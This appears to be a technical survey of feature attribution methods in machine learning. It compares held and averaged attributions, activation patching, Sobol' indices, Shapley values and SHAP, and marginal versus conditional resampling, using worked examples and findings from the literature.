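Interpretability researchers face this choice in activation patching, where they copy activations from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Noising, like resampling, starts with a run on the prompt of interest and replaces one activation with its value from a different, "corrupted" prompt. Denoising starts with a run on the corrupted prompt and inserts one activation from the prompt of interest.

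If the corrupted prompts are random draws from the data and the activations are independent, the average effect of noising equals the held attribution, and the average effect of denoising equals the averaged attribution.

Heimersheim and Nanda think people underrate how different the results from the two directions can be. They imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds only if it receives both words. Replacing the head's output in the original run with its output on random English words removes the answer, so the head's held attribution is large. Inserting its original output into a run on random words doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is missing, so its averaged attribution is close to zero. They describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary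 to maintain a behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it, and warn that neither implies the other.

The circuit in this example is an AND gate, which needs both of its inputs. In an OR gate, where either input is enough, denoising detects each input and noising detects neither. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose output is the sum of its inputs. They prove that noising and denoising each recover all the inputs to an ADDER gate, as we would expect from the proof for additive functions.

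They then use the disagreement to classify connections in real networks. A connection that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate, and one that both detect belongs to an ADDER gate. The method records only whether each effect is large enough to count. For example, the product at (6, 1) has a held attribution of 3 and an averaged attribution of 6 for x. If both counted as detections, the method would label a multiplication as an addition. Chen and colleagues warn of a related error, in which some ADDER gates are misclassified as AND or OR gates when noising and denoising select connections at different levels of detail. Comparing the sizes of the two effects would be a stricter test of additivity than checking that both are present.

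### Finding out which one a paper reports

Authors rarely use the words "held" and "averaged", and the same pair of ideas has a different name in nearly every paper.

| Source | Held | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| MacLeod and colleagues | generalized Wick product for one variable | its expected value over the other inputs |
| Covert and colleagues | remove individual | include individual |
| Fumagalli and colleagues | full effect | pure effect |
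| Heimersheim and Nanda | noising | denoising |

The names in each column match exactly only if the researcher removes inputs by resampling. Many of the methods in these papers insert a fixed value or train a new model instead, but the researcher must still make the same choice about what to do with the other inputs.

Of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues classify, only one adds a single input to an empty set. Several remove a single input from the full set, including occlusion, which blanks out part of an image, and the permutation test, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error grows. A scientist might well publish a permutation test and a partial dependence plot for the same model. For the simulated X₂, the plot would be flat, but shuffling the column would make the predictions much worse. A reader who assumed that both charts measure "importance"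 would wrongly conclude that they contradict each other.

When a paper does not state its formula, the reported numbers can narrow the possibilities. If two rows have the same value of an input but different attributions to it, the attributions are not averaged ones. If the attributions in every row add up to the output minus its average, SHAP is a likely candidate, because held and averaged attributions add up this way only when the model is additive. If each row has a single attribution rather than one per input, it may be the whole-input attribution, which cannot show which input was responsible.

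## Earlier forms of the same quantity

Mathematicians and statisticians had defined both the held and the averaged attribution long before 2023, often as a step towards measuring something else. For independent inputs, like those in the running example, several older definitions match the newer ones exactly. Differences usually arise because a method redraws the inputs in another way or handles their joint effects differently.

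### Influence in Boolean function analysis

A Boolean function takes a string of two-valued inputs and returns one of two outputs. For example, in an election with two candidates, each vote is an input of −1 or 1 and the winner is the output. A voter's influence is the probability, when all the votes are random, that changing their vote would change the winner. In a majority vote among three people, a vote matters only if the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each voter has an influence of 1/2.

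Flipping an input only makes sense if it has two values. To cover inputs with any number of values, O'Donnell (2014), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, redraws the input instead. The "coordinate Laplacian" of the i-th input is

L_i f = f − E_i f

where E_i f is the average output when we redraw the i-th input and keep the others. This is the held attribution, and the influence of the input is its mean square over the data. In the three-person vote, a voter's held attribution is 1 or −1 when the other two disagree and 0 when they agree. Its mean square is 1/2, the same as the influence we get by flipping votes.

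O'Donnell also shows that we can compute the influence by fixing the other inputs, taking the variance of the output as the chosen input varies, and averaging the results. For the bill xy, the variance as x varies is 0 at a price of 0, 6 at a price of 1 and 150 at a price of 5, so the influence of x is 156/3 = 52. The averaged attribution of x is 2(x − 3), and its variance is only 4 × 6 = 24.

### The decomposition behind both attributions

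The difference of 28 comes from the joint effect of size and price, which we can see by splitting the bill into four terms:

xy = 6 + 2(x − 3) + 3(y − 2) + (x − 3)(y − 2)

The first term is the average bill, the next two are the averaged attributions of x and y, and the last is the interaction term. At (6, 5) the terms are 6, 6, 9 and 9, which add to 30. The held attribution of x is the sum of the second and fourth terms, the two that involve x, or 6 + 9 = 15.

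We can split any function of independent inputs in this way if its output has finite variance. This is called the Hoeffding, Efron–Stein or ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) traces the version for tables of experimental results to Fisher and Mackenzie (1923). The general version replaces the averages in such a table with expected values, and *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) credits it to Hoeffding (1948).

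O'Donnell proves that a function has only one decomposition in which each term depends only on its own inputs and is uncorrelated with every function of fewer of those inputs. When the inputs are independent, the decomposition that MacLeod and colleagues propose has both properties, so it must be the one O'Donnell describes.

Because the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the output. For the bill, this is 24 + 42 + 28 = 94. The influence of x is the sum of the variances of the terms that involve x, 24 + 28 = 52, and the influence of y is 42 + 28 = 70.

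### Sobol' indices

Sensitivity analysis studies how uncertainty about a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty about its output. Its two best-known measures, the first-order index and the total index, divide these variances by the variance of the output. The first-order index uses the variance of the averaged attribution, and the total index uses the variance of the held attribution. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) credits the first-order index to Sobol' (1993) and the total index to Homma and Saltelli (1996). For x, the first-order index is 24/94 = 0.26 and the total index is 52/94 = 0.55. For y, they are 0.45 and 0.74.

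In *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (2016), Kucherenko and Song collect all the terms of the decomposition that involve one input, show that their sum is the output minus its average over that input, and define the total index as the mean square of this difference divided by the variance. A total Sobol' index is therefore an influence divided by the variance of the output. According to *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016), Sobol' arrived at the decomposition by generalising a Fourier basis. Boolean function analysis uses the same kind of basis, which explains the resemblance.

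Modellers use the total index to find inputs that they can safely fix at a default value. The first-order index is not safe for this purpose, as a standard test function in Kucherenko and Song shows. In its simplest form, the function is a product of independent factors, one per input, each with mean 1 and variance 1/3. With ten factors, their formulas give each input a first-order index of about 0.02 and a total index of about 0.26. A modeller who fixed every input with a first-order index below 0.05 would fix all ten and turn the model into a constant.

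A large gap between the two indices indicates strong interactions, as *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* points out. Kucherenko and Song overlook this in another example, where they say that the indices of x are equal for any function a(z)x + b(z), where z is the other inputs. The bill has this form, with the price as a(z), but its indices for x are 0.26 and 0.55. The two indices are equal only if a(z) does not vary with z.

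### Situational importance and prediction difference

Influence and Sobol' indices describe an input's importance over a whole dataset. Researchers who wanted to explain a single prediction arrived at the same attributions from regression. A linear regression coefficient measures how much the output changes per unit of an input, but not how much a particular value of that input contributed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, measure this contribution by "situational importance", a term they take from Achen (1982) for the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the input's value and its mean.

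Their example is the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the situational importances are 1 and −1, so they cancel and the output equals its average of 4. Since the held and averaged attributions are the same for a linear function, situational importance is an earlier form of both. We have to choose between the two attributions only when we extend situational importance to models with interactions.

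The first general methods chose the held attribution. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed one in 2008, which compares a prediction with what the model would predict if it did not know one of the inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko write the formula behind such methods as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) − E[f(x₁, …, Xᵢ, …, xₙ)]

where only the i-th input is random. This is the held attribution in almost the same notation.

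*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) developed this approach further. It uses conditional resampling, which is equivalent to unconditional resampling when the inputs are independent. In that case, its score for models that predict a quantity is the held attribution.

For classifiers, PredDiff instead subtracts the logarithm of the average probability from the logarithm of the actual one. In the earlier example, where an input of 3 gave a probability of 0.953 against an average of 0.817, the PredDiff score is log₂(0.953/0.817) = 0.22. The ordinary definition, with the log-probability as the output, gives a higher score of 0.29 because the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. For the same reason, the PredDiff scores for inputs of 0, 3 and 6 average −0.07 instead of zero.

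Blücher and colleagues chose logarithms so that two inputs would have no joint effect if they are independent of each other within every class. They show that differences in raw probabilities or log-odds lack this property. In PredDiff, an input's "main effect" includes its joint effects with the other inputs and corresponds to the held attribution, whereas statisticians use the term for the averaged attribution.

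### Quantitative Input Influence

Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick developed Quantitative Input Influence in 2016 to audit automated decisions. An auditor picks a quantity of interest, redraws one input independently of the others, and measures how much the quantity changes on average. If the quantity is the model's output for one person, the result is the held attribution under marginal resampling. The auditor can also pick a property of a group, such as the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates, but the result is then a different quantity because it does not explain any one person's output.

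Methods that redraw several inputs at once differ in how they draw them. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) classifies dozens of methods by how they remove inputs. Quantitative Input Influence redraws each input separately, so the values of two inputs may come from different rows of the data. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, draws them together from one row. When only one input is redrawn, the two procedures are the same.

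Gevaert and Saeys also list an early method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that makes every possible value equally likely, however often it occurs in the data. This can change even the attribution to a single input. If 6 appeared in only one of a thousand rows, the step function's attribution at 6 would be 2/3 under this method instead of 0.999.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko object to the held attribution because it can be zero for every input. Their example is an OR gate whose two inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, both held attributions are 0, although the output is 1/4 above its average of 3/4. The averaged attributions are 1/4 each, so they sum to 1/2, which is more than the 1/4 difference.

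They solve this with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Let v(S) be the expected output when the inputs in a set S have their reference values and we redraw the others. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which the expected output changes when we learn input i, over all the orders in which we could learn the inputs.

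With two inputs, each comes first in one order and last in the other, so its Shapley value is the mean of its averaged and held attributions. For the bill at (6, 5), this gives (6 + 15)/2 = 10.5 for x and (9 + 18)/2 = 13.5 for y, as before. For the OR gate, each input gets (1/4 + 0)/2 = 1/8, and the total is the required 1/4.

The decomposition gives the same answer. Each input is credited with its own term and half of the interaction term, so x gets 6 + 9/2 = 10.5. Additive functions, including linear ones, have no interaction term, so all three attributions agree.

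With more than two inputs, the Shapley value is generally not the average of the held and averaged attributions. In the three-input function that Fumagalli and colleagues use, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the averaged attribution of x₁ at (1, −1, 1) is 1 and the held one is −1, so their average is 0. The Shapley value is x₁ plus half of x₁x₂ and a third of x₁x₂x₃, which is 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With ten inputs, the held and averaged attributions each have a weight of a tenth in the Shapley value, and the rest goes to cases where we hold some of the other inputs and average over the others.

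SHAP applies the Shapley value to a model's predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known inputs S, then approximates it by treating the inputs as independent. Researchers still dispute whether to use the conditional expectation or the independent version when inputs are correlated.

### What the Shapley value gains and costs

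The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other method has the same set of desirable properties. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists five. Three are already familiar: linearity, efficiency (completeness, measured from the average output) and dummy (another name for sensitivity). The fourth, symmetry, gives equal attributions to two inputs that always contribute equally. The fifth, monotonicity, means that if an input always contributes at least as much in one model as in another, its attribution in the first model is at least as high.

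The held and averaged attributions have all of these properties except efficiency, so the reason to prefer Shapley values to either of them is the need for attributions that add up to the total. The axioms also give a unique answer only once v(S) is defined. Gevaert and Saeys point out that because the axioms leave this definition open, several methods can satisfy them and still give contradictory attributions.

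Efficiency can make an attribution harder to interpret. For the order of six free items, at (6, 0), the held attribution of x is 0, but its Shapley value is (6 + 0)/2 = 3 pounds. The Shapley value would give the wrong answer to a customer who asked how the size of the order affected this bill. It is useful for dividing the deviation of −6 pounds between size and price, since y gets −9 and the two values sum to −6. Blücher and colleagues call the lack of efficiency an asset in models with interactions, where a single score per input hides the joint effects.

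The Shapley value also takes much more computation. For ten inputs, the exact formula needs the expected output for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, while all ten held attributions together need only ten expected outputs and the actual one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, avoid the exponential computation by sampling. In the version they describe in 2014, each step draws a random order of the inputs and a random row of the data. Inputs before i in the order keep their reference values, and those after it take their values from the row. The algorithm runs the model once with i's reference value and once with its value from the row, then records the difference. The average difference approaches the Shapley value as the number of steps grows.

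We can divide the variance of the output among the inputs in the same way as we divide a single output. The resulting shares are called "Shapley effects", which *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* credits to Owen (2014). For the bill, x and y each get half of the joint variance of 28.

| Share of the joint effect | x at (6, 5) | y at (6, 5) | Sum | Variance for x | Variance for y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
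| None (averaged, first-order) | 6 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 42 | 66 |
| Half (Shapley) | 10.5 | 13.5 | 24 | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| All (held, total) | 15 | 18 | 33 | 52 | 70 | 122 |

In the first and last rows, each variance is the mean square of the corresponding attribution. But in the middle row, the mean square of x's Shapley values is 31, not 38, because halving the interaction term divides its variance by four. Squaring and averaging SHAP values therefore does not give the Shapley effects.

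Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that, when inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value averaged over all rows where it takes a given value equals the averaged attribution. For orders of six items, the Shapley values of x are 10.5, 4.5 and 3 at prices of 5, 1 and 0, and their mean is 6. A chart of an input's average SHAP values against the input is then a partial dependence plot, shifted vertically, and it can hide effects that cancel out when averaged.

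### Bringing the methods together

Since late 2024, several papers have organised these methods by the decomposition they share. Gevaert and Saeys prove that, under mild conditions, a removal-based attribution depends only on which behaviour of the model it explains, how it decomposes that behaviour, and how it weights the parts. Their result also covers methods that were not designed with game theory in mind. When inputs are redrawn in the same way, the held, averaged and Shapley attributions differ only in their weights.

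In a 2025 conference paper, Fumagalli and colleagues call the Shapley value the "partial effect", which lies between the pure and full effects. They also apply their framework to the variance of a model's predictions. In a model of Californian house prices, median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, largely through its interactions with latitude and longitude. A report of pure effects alone would have made income look unimportant. The inputs in that dataset are correlated, so the variance does not split as cleanly as in the bill.

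*GRANITE* (2026) builds on the same framework to look for regions of the data where different explanations agree. The simulation by Goldstein and colleagues shows why this could work. In that simulation, the effect of X₂ reverses with the sign of a third input, so its averaged attribution over all the data is zero. If we split the data by that sign and redraw X₂ within each half, the model is additive in both halves, and the held, averaged and Shapley attributions agree.

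Two other papers from 2026 start from the decomposition and build Shapley values from its terms. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) does this for inputs that take a limited set of values. The resulting Shapley values equal SHAP values when the inputs are independent and extend them to dependent inputs. One example explains the probability that a network assigns to the digit 3 for images of handwritten digits with two-valued pixels.

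*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares estimated main effects with SHAP explanations and finds strong overall agreement across its datasets and models. Some of this agreement is expected even when interactions are strong, because with independent inputs the SHAP values for a given value of an input average to its main effect. In the bill, the SHAP values 10.5, 4.5 and 3 are scattered around the main effect of 6. The spread around the main effect is therefore more informative than the match between the curves, since an additive model would have no spread.

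## Correlated inputs and the choice of data

An attribution depends on the data from which we draw replacements. Suppose the shop in the running example also sells to wholesale customers, who order 6, 9 or 12 items equally often. The average order is 3 items for the original customers and 9 for the wholesale ones. With the identity function, an order for 6 items therefore has an attribution of 3 if we draw replacements from the original customers and −3 if we draw them from the wholesale ones, and both values are correct.

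### Choosing the population

For a function of one input, the population affects the attribution only through the average output. Switching to wholesale customers lowers every attribution for the identity function by 6, which moves the zero point but leaves the differences between the attributions of reference inputs unchanged.

Changing the data can shift the attributions of different inputs by different amounts, which can change their ranking. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) discuss an example they credit to Sundararajan and Najmi. The function is x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q, so at (2, 2) their attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.5, although the function treats the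 inputs identically and both have the same value.

Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value farther from its mean contributes more to the output's departure from its own mean. This is a good reply if we want to know why the output is unusual. To compare how heavily the function weights each input, we can look at the coefficients, which are equal.

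The dependence on a population is sometimes useful. Suppose a bank's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income. An applicant earns £40,000, while the average is £35,000 among all applicants and £55,000 among those who got loans. The attribution of income is +0.05 relative to all applicants and −0.15 relative to those who got loans. A rejected applicant who asks how they differ from successful ones needs the second number. This is the kind of contrastive explanation that Merrick and Taly describe.

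Attributions depend on the data used for resampling, which is a defect when nobody chose that data deliberately. Sick people make up a larger share of hospital records than of the public, so attributions based on those records compare each patient with a sicker population, whether or not the doctor wanted that comparison. If a company updates its dataset every month, a customer's attributions will change even if the customer and the model stay the same.

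No distribution is neutral, because even a uniform distribution depends on the scale used to record the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a uniform distribution in one example and describe it as assuming no prior over the inputs. But suppose the model outputs x². If x is uniform between 0 and 6, the average output is 12, so the attribution at x0 = 6 is 36 − 12 = 24. If we record the square instead and make it uniform between 0 and 36, the average is 18 and the attribution falls to 18.

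Choosing a narrower population can also make independent inputs correlated. Suppose we keep only the pairs (x, y) in the running example that add up to at least 6. Four of the nine remain, and the only one where x is 3 has a y of 5. The same could happen when a bank compares applicants with successful ones, since successful applicants with low incomes probably have other strengths.

### Two ways to redraw an input

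When inputs are correlated, we have to decide whether the replacement for x should take y into account. Marginal resampling draws x from the whole dataset, whereas conditional resampling draws it only from rows that have the actual value of y. The two held attributions are:

- Marginal: f(x0, y0) − E[f(X, y0)]
- Conditional: f(x0, y0) − E[f(X, y0) | Y = y0]

The vertical bar means "given that". To compute the averaged attribution of x, we hold x at x0 and average the output over either all values of y or only those that occur with x0. The two methods agree if the inputs are independent.

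Many papers call marginal resampling "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional resampling "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where real data lie. Covert and colleagues list SHAP under both kinds because its definition uses one kind and its usual computation uses the other.

The difference is clearest when one input always equals the other. Let X be 0, 3 or 6 with equal probability, as before, but let Y always equal X, so that only the pairs (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 6) occur. The function is f(x, y) = x, which ignores y, and the reference inputs are (6, 6).

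| Input | Resampling | Held | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Marginal | 3 | 3 |
| y | Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| x | Conditional | 0 | 3 |
| y | Conditional | 0 | 3 |

Under marginal resampling, redrawing x lowers the average output from 6 to 3, and redrawing y changes nothing. The attributions match the formula for f.

When y is 6, x is always 6, so redrawing x under conditional resampling always returns 6. The held attribution of x is therefore 0, even though x is the only input the function uses. The function ignores y, but the averaged attribution of y is 3 because learning that y is 6 tells us that x is 6, which raises our prediction of the output from 3 to 6. The held and averaged attributions can therefore differ for an additive function, which never happens under marginal resampling.

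If the function were y instead of x, the conditional attributions would be the same, because the two functions agree on every row of the data and conditional resampling evaluates them only on those rows.

### The argument for marginal resampling

Janzing and colleagues use almost the same example, with inputs of 0 and 1, to argue that conditional resampling is the wrong way to explain a model. They distinguish a property of a person from the number we enter into the model. A patient's height and weight are related, but we can enter any combination of the two. Within the model, the inputs cause the output, and we can find the effect of one input by setting it and leaving the others unchanged.

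Observing an input is different from setting it. If we observe that x is 6, we also learn something about the other inputs, perhaps because they share a cause with x. The change in our prediction then combines the effect of x with the effects of the others. Judea Pearl's theory of causation distinguishes observing from setting, and Janzing and colleagues show that the average output after setting an input equals the average under marginal resampling. This result requires no knowledge of how the properties described by the inputs cause one another.

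They therefore object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately. They think the marginal average was the right quantity all along, although the original SHAP paper treats it as an approximation. They also explain why an unused input can get credit even though Shapley values give nothing to a player who contributes nothing. That rule applies to the expected outputs v(S), which depend on y under conditional resampling even when f does not.

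Their experiments are weaker support than this argument. In one, they used smartphone sensor data with 561 columns and 10,299 rows. They repeatedly picked four columns at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and computed Shapley values by both methods. They judged the marginal values more accurate because they were closer to the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. But that formula is the marginal attribution for a linear function, so the comparison was almost certain to favor the marginal method.

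### Inputs that never occur

Marginal resampling in the Y = X example produces nine pairs, and six of them never occur in the data. This is harmless if the function is known to be x, but a trained model may behave strangely on such pairs.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested this on simulated data with a known formula. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. Each input was uniform between 0 and 1, and only the first two were correlated. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 observations, then ran permutation tests, shuffling one column at a time. They repeated the simulation 50 times.

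When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for linear models, forests and networks. When the correlation between the first two inputs was 0.9, shuffling ranked both of them too high for forests and networks, above the other three inputs with the same weight and often above the ninth input as well. It still ranked the inputs correctly for linear models with the same correlated data, so correlation alone could not explain the errors.

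Hooker and Mentch attribute the misleading results of shuffling correlated inputs to extrapolation. Shuffling one of two correlated columns pairs small values of one with large values of the other, and flexible models were trained on almost no such cases. Their example is a model with inputs for gender and pregnancy, which would have to make predictions for pregnant men.

A simpler simulation, in which the outcome depends on x₁ but not on x₂, shows why a forest's predictions can still change with x₂. A forest consists of decision trees, each of which predicts by averaging the training outcomes in one region. If x₁ is small and x₂ is large, there is little data nearby, so some trees use outcomes from cases where both inputs are small and others use cases where both are large. Neural networks have a different problem in places without data, where their predictions vary much more from one training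 run to another.

The attribution to x₂ is accurate in that the trained forest does respond to x₂ in those regions, but it is misleading as a description of how the forest handles ordinary cases or how the outcome depends on x₂.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 inputs. The model explained about 92% of the variance in prices on test data. For one row it predicted a price of $6,000, but the SHAP value for the property-tax rate was $448,000. The SHAP computation had combined values from different rows, and the model's prediction for one of these combinations was −$1 million.

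In the same regression, a land-zoning input had an importance of about 220 when Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled its column freely, although the variance of the prices is only about 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the importance fell to about 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, perhaps because a forest predicts by averaging outcomes it has already seen and so can't return a price of minus a million. We should therefore check how the model behaves on spliced inputs, for example by plotting its predictions for them next to its predictions for real rows, as Borgonovo and colleagues do.

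The problem affects other kinds of explanation. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which gradient-based methods attribute importance to an input that has no effect on the model's behaviour on the data. Sarpong and Commey note that many tests of attributions also replace inputs with zeros or random draws, so an attribution can pass such a test because the model performs badly on unusual inputs.

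### The argument for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that a model's formula is a poor guide to its behaviour when inputs are correlated, because many formulas give the same outputs on the data. In the Y = X example, adding 10(x − y) to the function x changes no output in the data. The new function, 11x − 10y, has marginal attributions at (6, 6) of 33 for x and −30 for y, compared with 3 and 0 for the original function. Its conditional attributions are unchanged.

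They conclude that explanations should depend only on what the model does with realistic inputs. They also show that marginal attributions can miss a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive attribute such as sex.

A defender of marginal resampling could reply that x and 11x − 10y are different programs. At (6, 0) the first returns 6 and the second returns 66. If a data-entry error or a change in the population produces such a pair once the model is in use, the difference will matter, and only the marginal attributions reveal it in advance.

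In one experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of cases, every input was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every case correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give the five reversed inputs the five largest Shapley values, and Frye and colleagues counted any other result as an error.

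A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every level. The marginal method failed because its average, which should represent normal cases, included many artificial outliers. An outlier in this dataset is a case whose inputs don't match, and splicing two normal cases together can create one. The task suits conditional resampling unusually well because the detector's only purpose is to identify broken correlations, but fraud detection and fault detection are real tasks of this kind.

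Frye and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model, conditional attributions measure how well each input predicts the outcome. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these inputs and measured the average gain in accuracy from adding each input. The gains matched the original forest's conditional Shapley values but not its marginal ones.

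### The difficulties of conditional resampling

To resample an input conditionally, we need to know which values it takes when the other inputs have their actual values. In a small table of yes-or-no answers, we can look for rows that match on the other inputs. With nine other columns of precise measurements, the only matching row is usually the one we are explaining, and every attribution computed this way is then zero.

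Researchers therefore use approximations. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) draws replacements from the training rows most similar on the known inputs. Frye and colleagues try both training a model to generate plausible values for the missing inputs and training one to predict the original model's output directly from incomplete inputs. The second method was more accurate on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model, but they have to retrain it for each model they explain.

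Either way, as Sarpong and Commey point out, the explanation relies on another model that someone must check. In the housing example, Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling in two ways. One converts all the values to a bell curve, predicts an input from the others, and shuffles the prediction errors. The other uses "knockoffs", artificial copies designed to preserve the correlations. The importance of the zoning input was 0.72 with the first method but 54 with the second. Their proofs guarantee both methods only if the correlations have a particular form, called a Gaussian copula, which real data may not have.

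Even with perfect knowledge of the data, conditional attributions depend on which other columns are in the table. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* demonstrates this with health records from 25,535 people, using a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When body-mass index is added to the inputs being explained, it receives conditional credit and the credit of the other inputs falls, even though the model never uses body-mass index.

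The credit moves gradually as the correlation rises. In a simulation from the same paper, the function is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the inputs follow bell curves centred on 0, and each reference input is 1. When the inputs are independent, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, their conditional values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, while their marginal values remain 2 and 3. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values are 2.45 and 2.55.

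Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that if a table contains m columns with identical information and the model uses only one of them, conditional Shapley values give each of the m columns 1/m of the credit. In the Y = X example, x and y get 1.5 each. Anyone could therefore make an important input look minor by adding copies of it.

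They also prove that the sign of an unused input's attribution can depend on the dataset. Take the function f(x, y) = x, which doesn't use y. If Y equals X, the averaged attribution of y = 6 is 3. If Y equals 6 − X, y = 6 occurs only with x = 0, and the attribution is −3.

Their experiment supports the proofs less than they suggest. They added a copy of each of 20 inputs to a malware detector and found that the originals lost 49.5% of their credit, close to the predicted 50%. They describe the detector as fixed, but they explain the results partly by how the learning algorithm selected among originals and copies, which suggests that they retrained it with the copies included. A retrained detector may use both, in which case marginal attributions would shift as well. With another learning algorithm, the median loss across settings was about 29%, and some inputs gained credit.

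### Explaining the model or explaining the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the right method depends on the question, with marginal attributions suited to questions about a particular model and conditional ones to questions about the process that produced the data. The paper tests each claim with an example.

The first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the inputs by Shapley value and changed up to ten of them, in order, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, since the conditional ranking included inputs that had little effect on the model. As in the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, the test favours the marginal method, because for a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly the change in output from setting an input to its average. This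 property also makes the marginal attribution useful to an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

In the second example, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a type of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want the conditional ranking, because the model may have kept the wrong gene from a correlated group.

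Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, gave a similar benefit. Marginal attribution then recovered more of the 40. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional computation took six hours, so even for questions about the data, changing the model may be better than changing the attribution.

The paper also says that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the people it affects, which doesn't help in judging its impact on them. The objection is stronger for an auditor who wants to know how a lending model treats a particular town, where income and postcode are correlated, than for an engineer looking for a bug.

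Questions about causes in the world may need a third approach. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) considers inputs that cause other inputs. Suppose X causes Y, the two are always equal, and the model uses only y. Changing x in the world would change y and therefore the output, but the marginal attribution of x is 0. Conditional resampling gives x an averaged attribution of 3, which includes this indirect effect. But if the model uses only x, conditional resampling also gives y an attribution of 3, even though changing y in the world would not change x or the output. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know the direction of causation, and the data alone may not reveal it.

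Conditional resampling does not necessarily make rankings more stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated inputs have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders with or without conditional resampling. In a simulation where the effects differed slightly, the order flipped at rates of 0.479 and 0.337 under two settings of the SHAP software. The proof is stronger evidence than the simulation, which the paper cautions tests the software's "interventional" mode rather than conditional attribution as the theory defines it.

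Explanations from marginal methods may be easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports a study in which professional analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws each missing input separately. This version ignores even the correlations among the missing inputs, so it produces the most unrealistic combinations. An explanation can therefore seem clear while relying on cases that could never happen.

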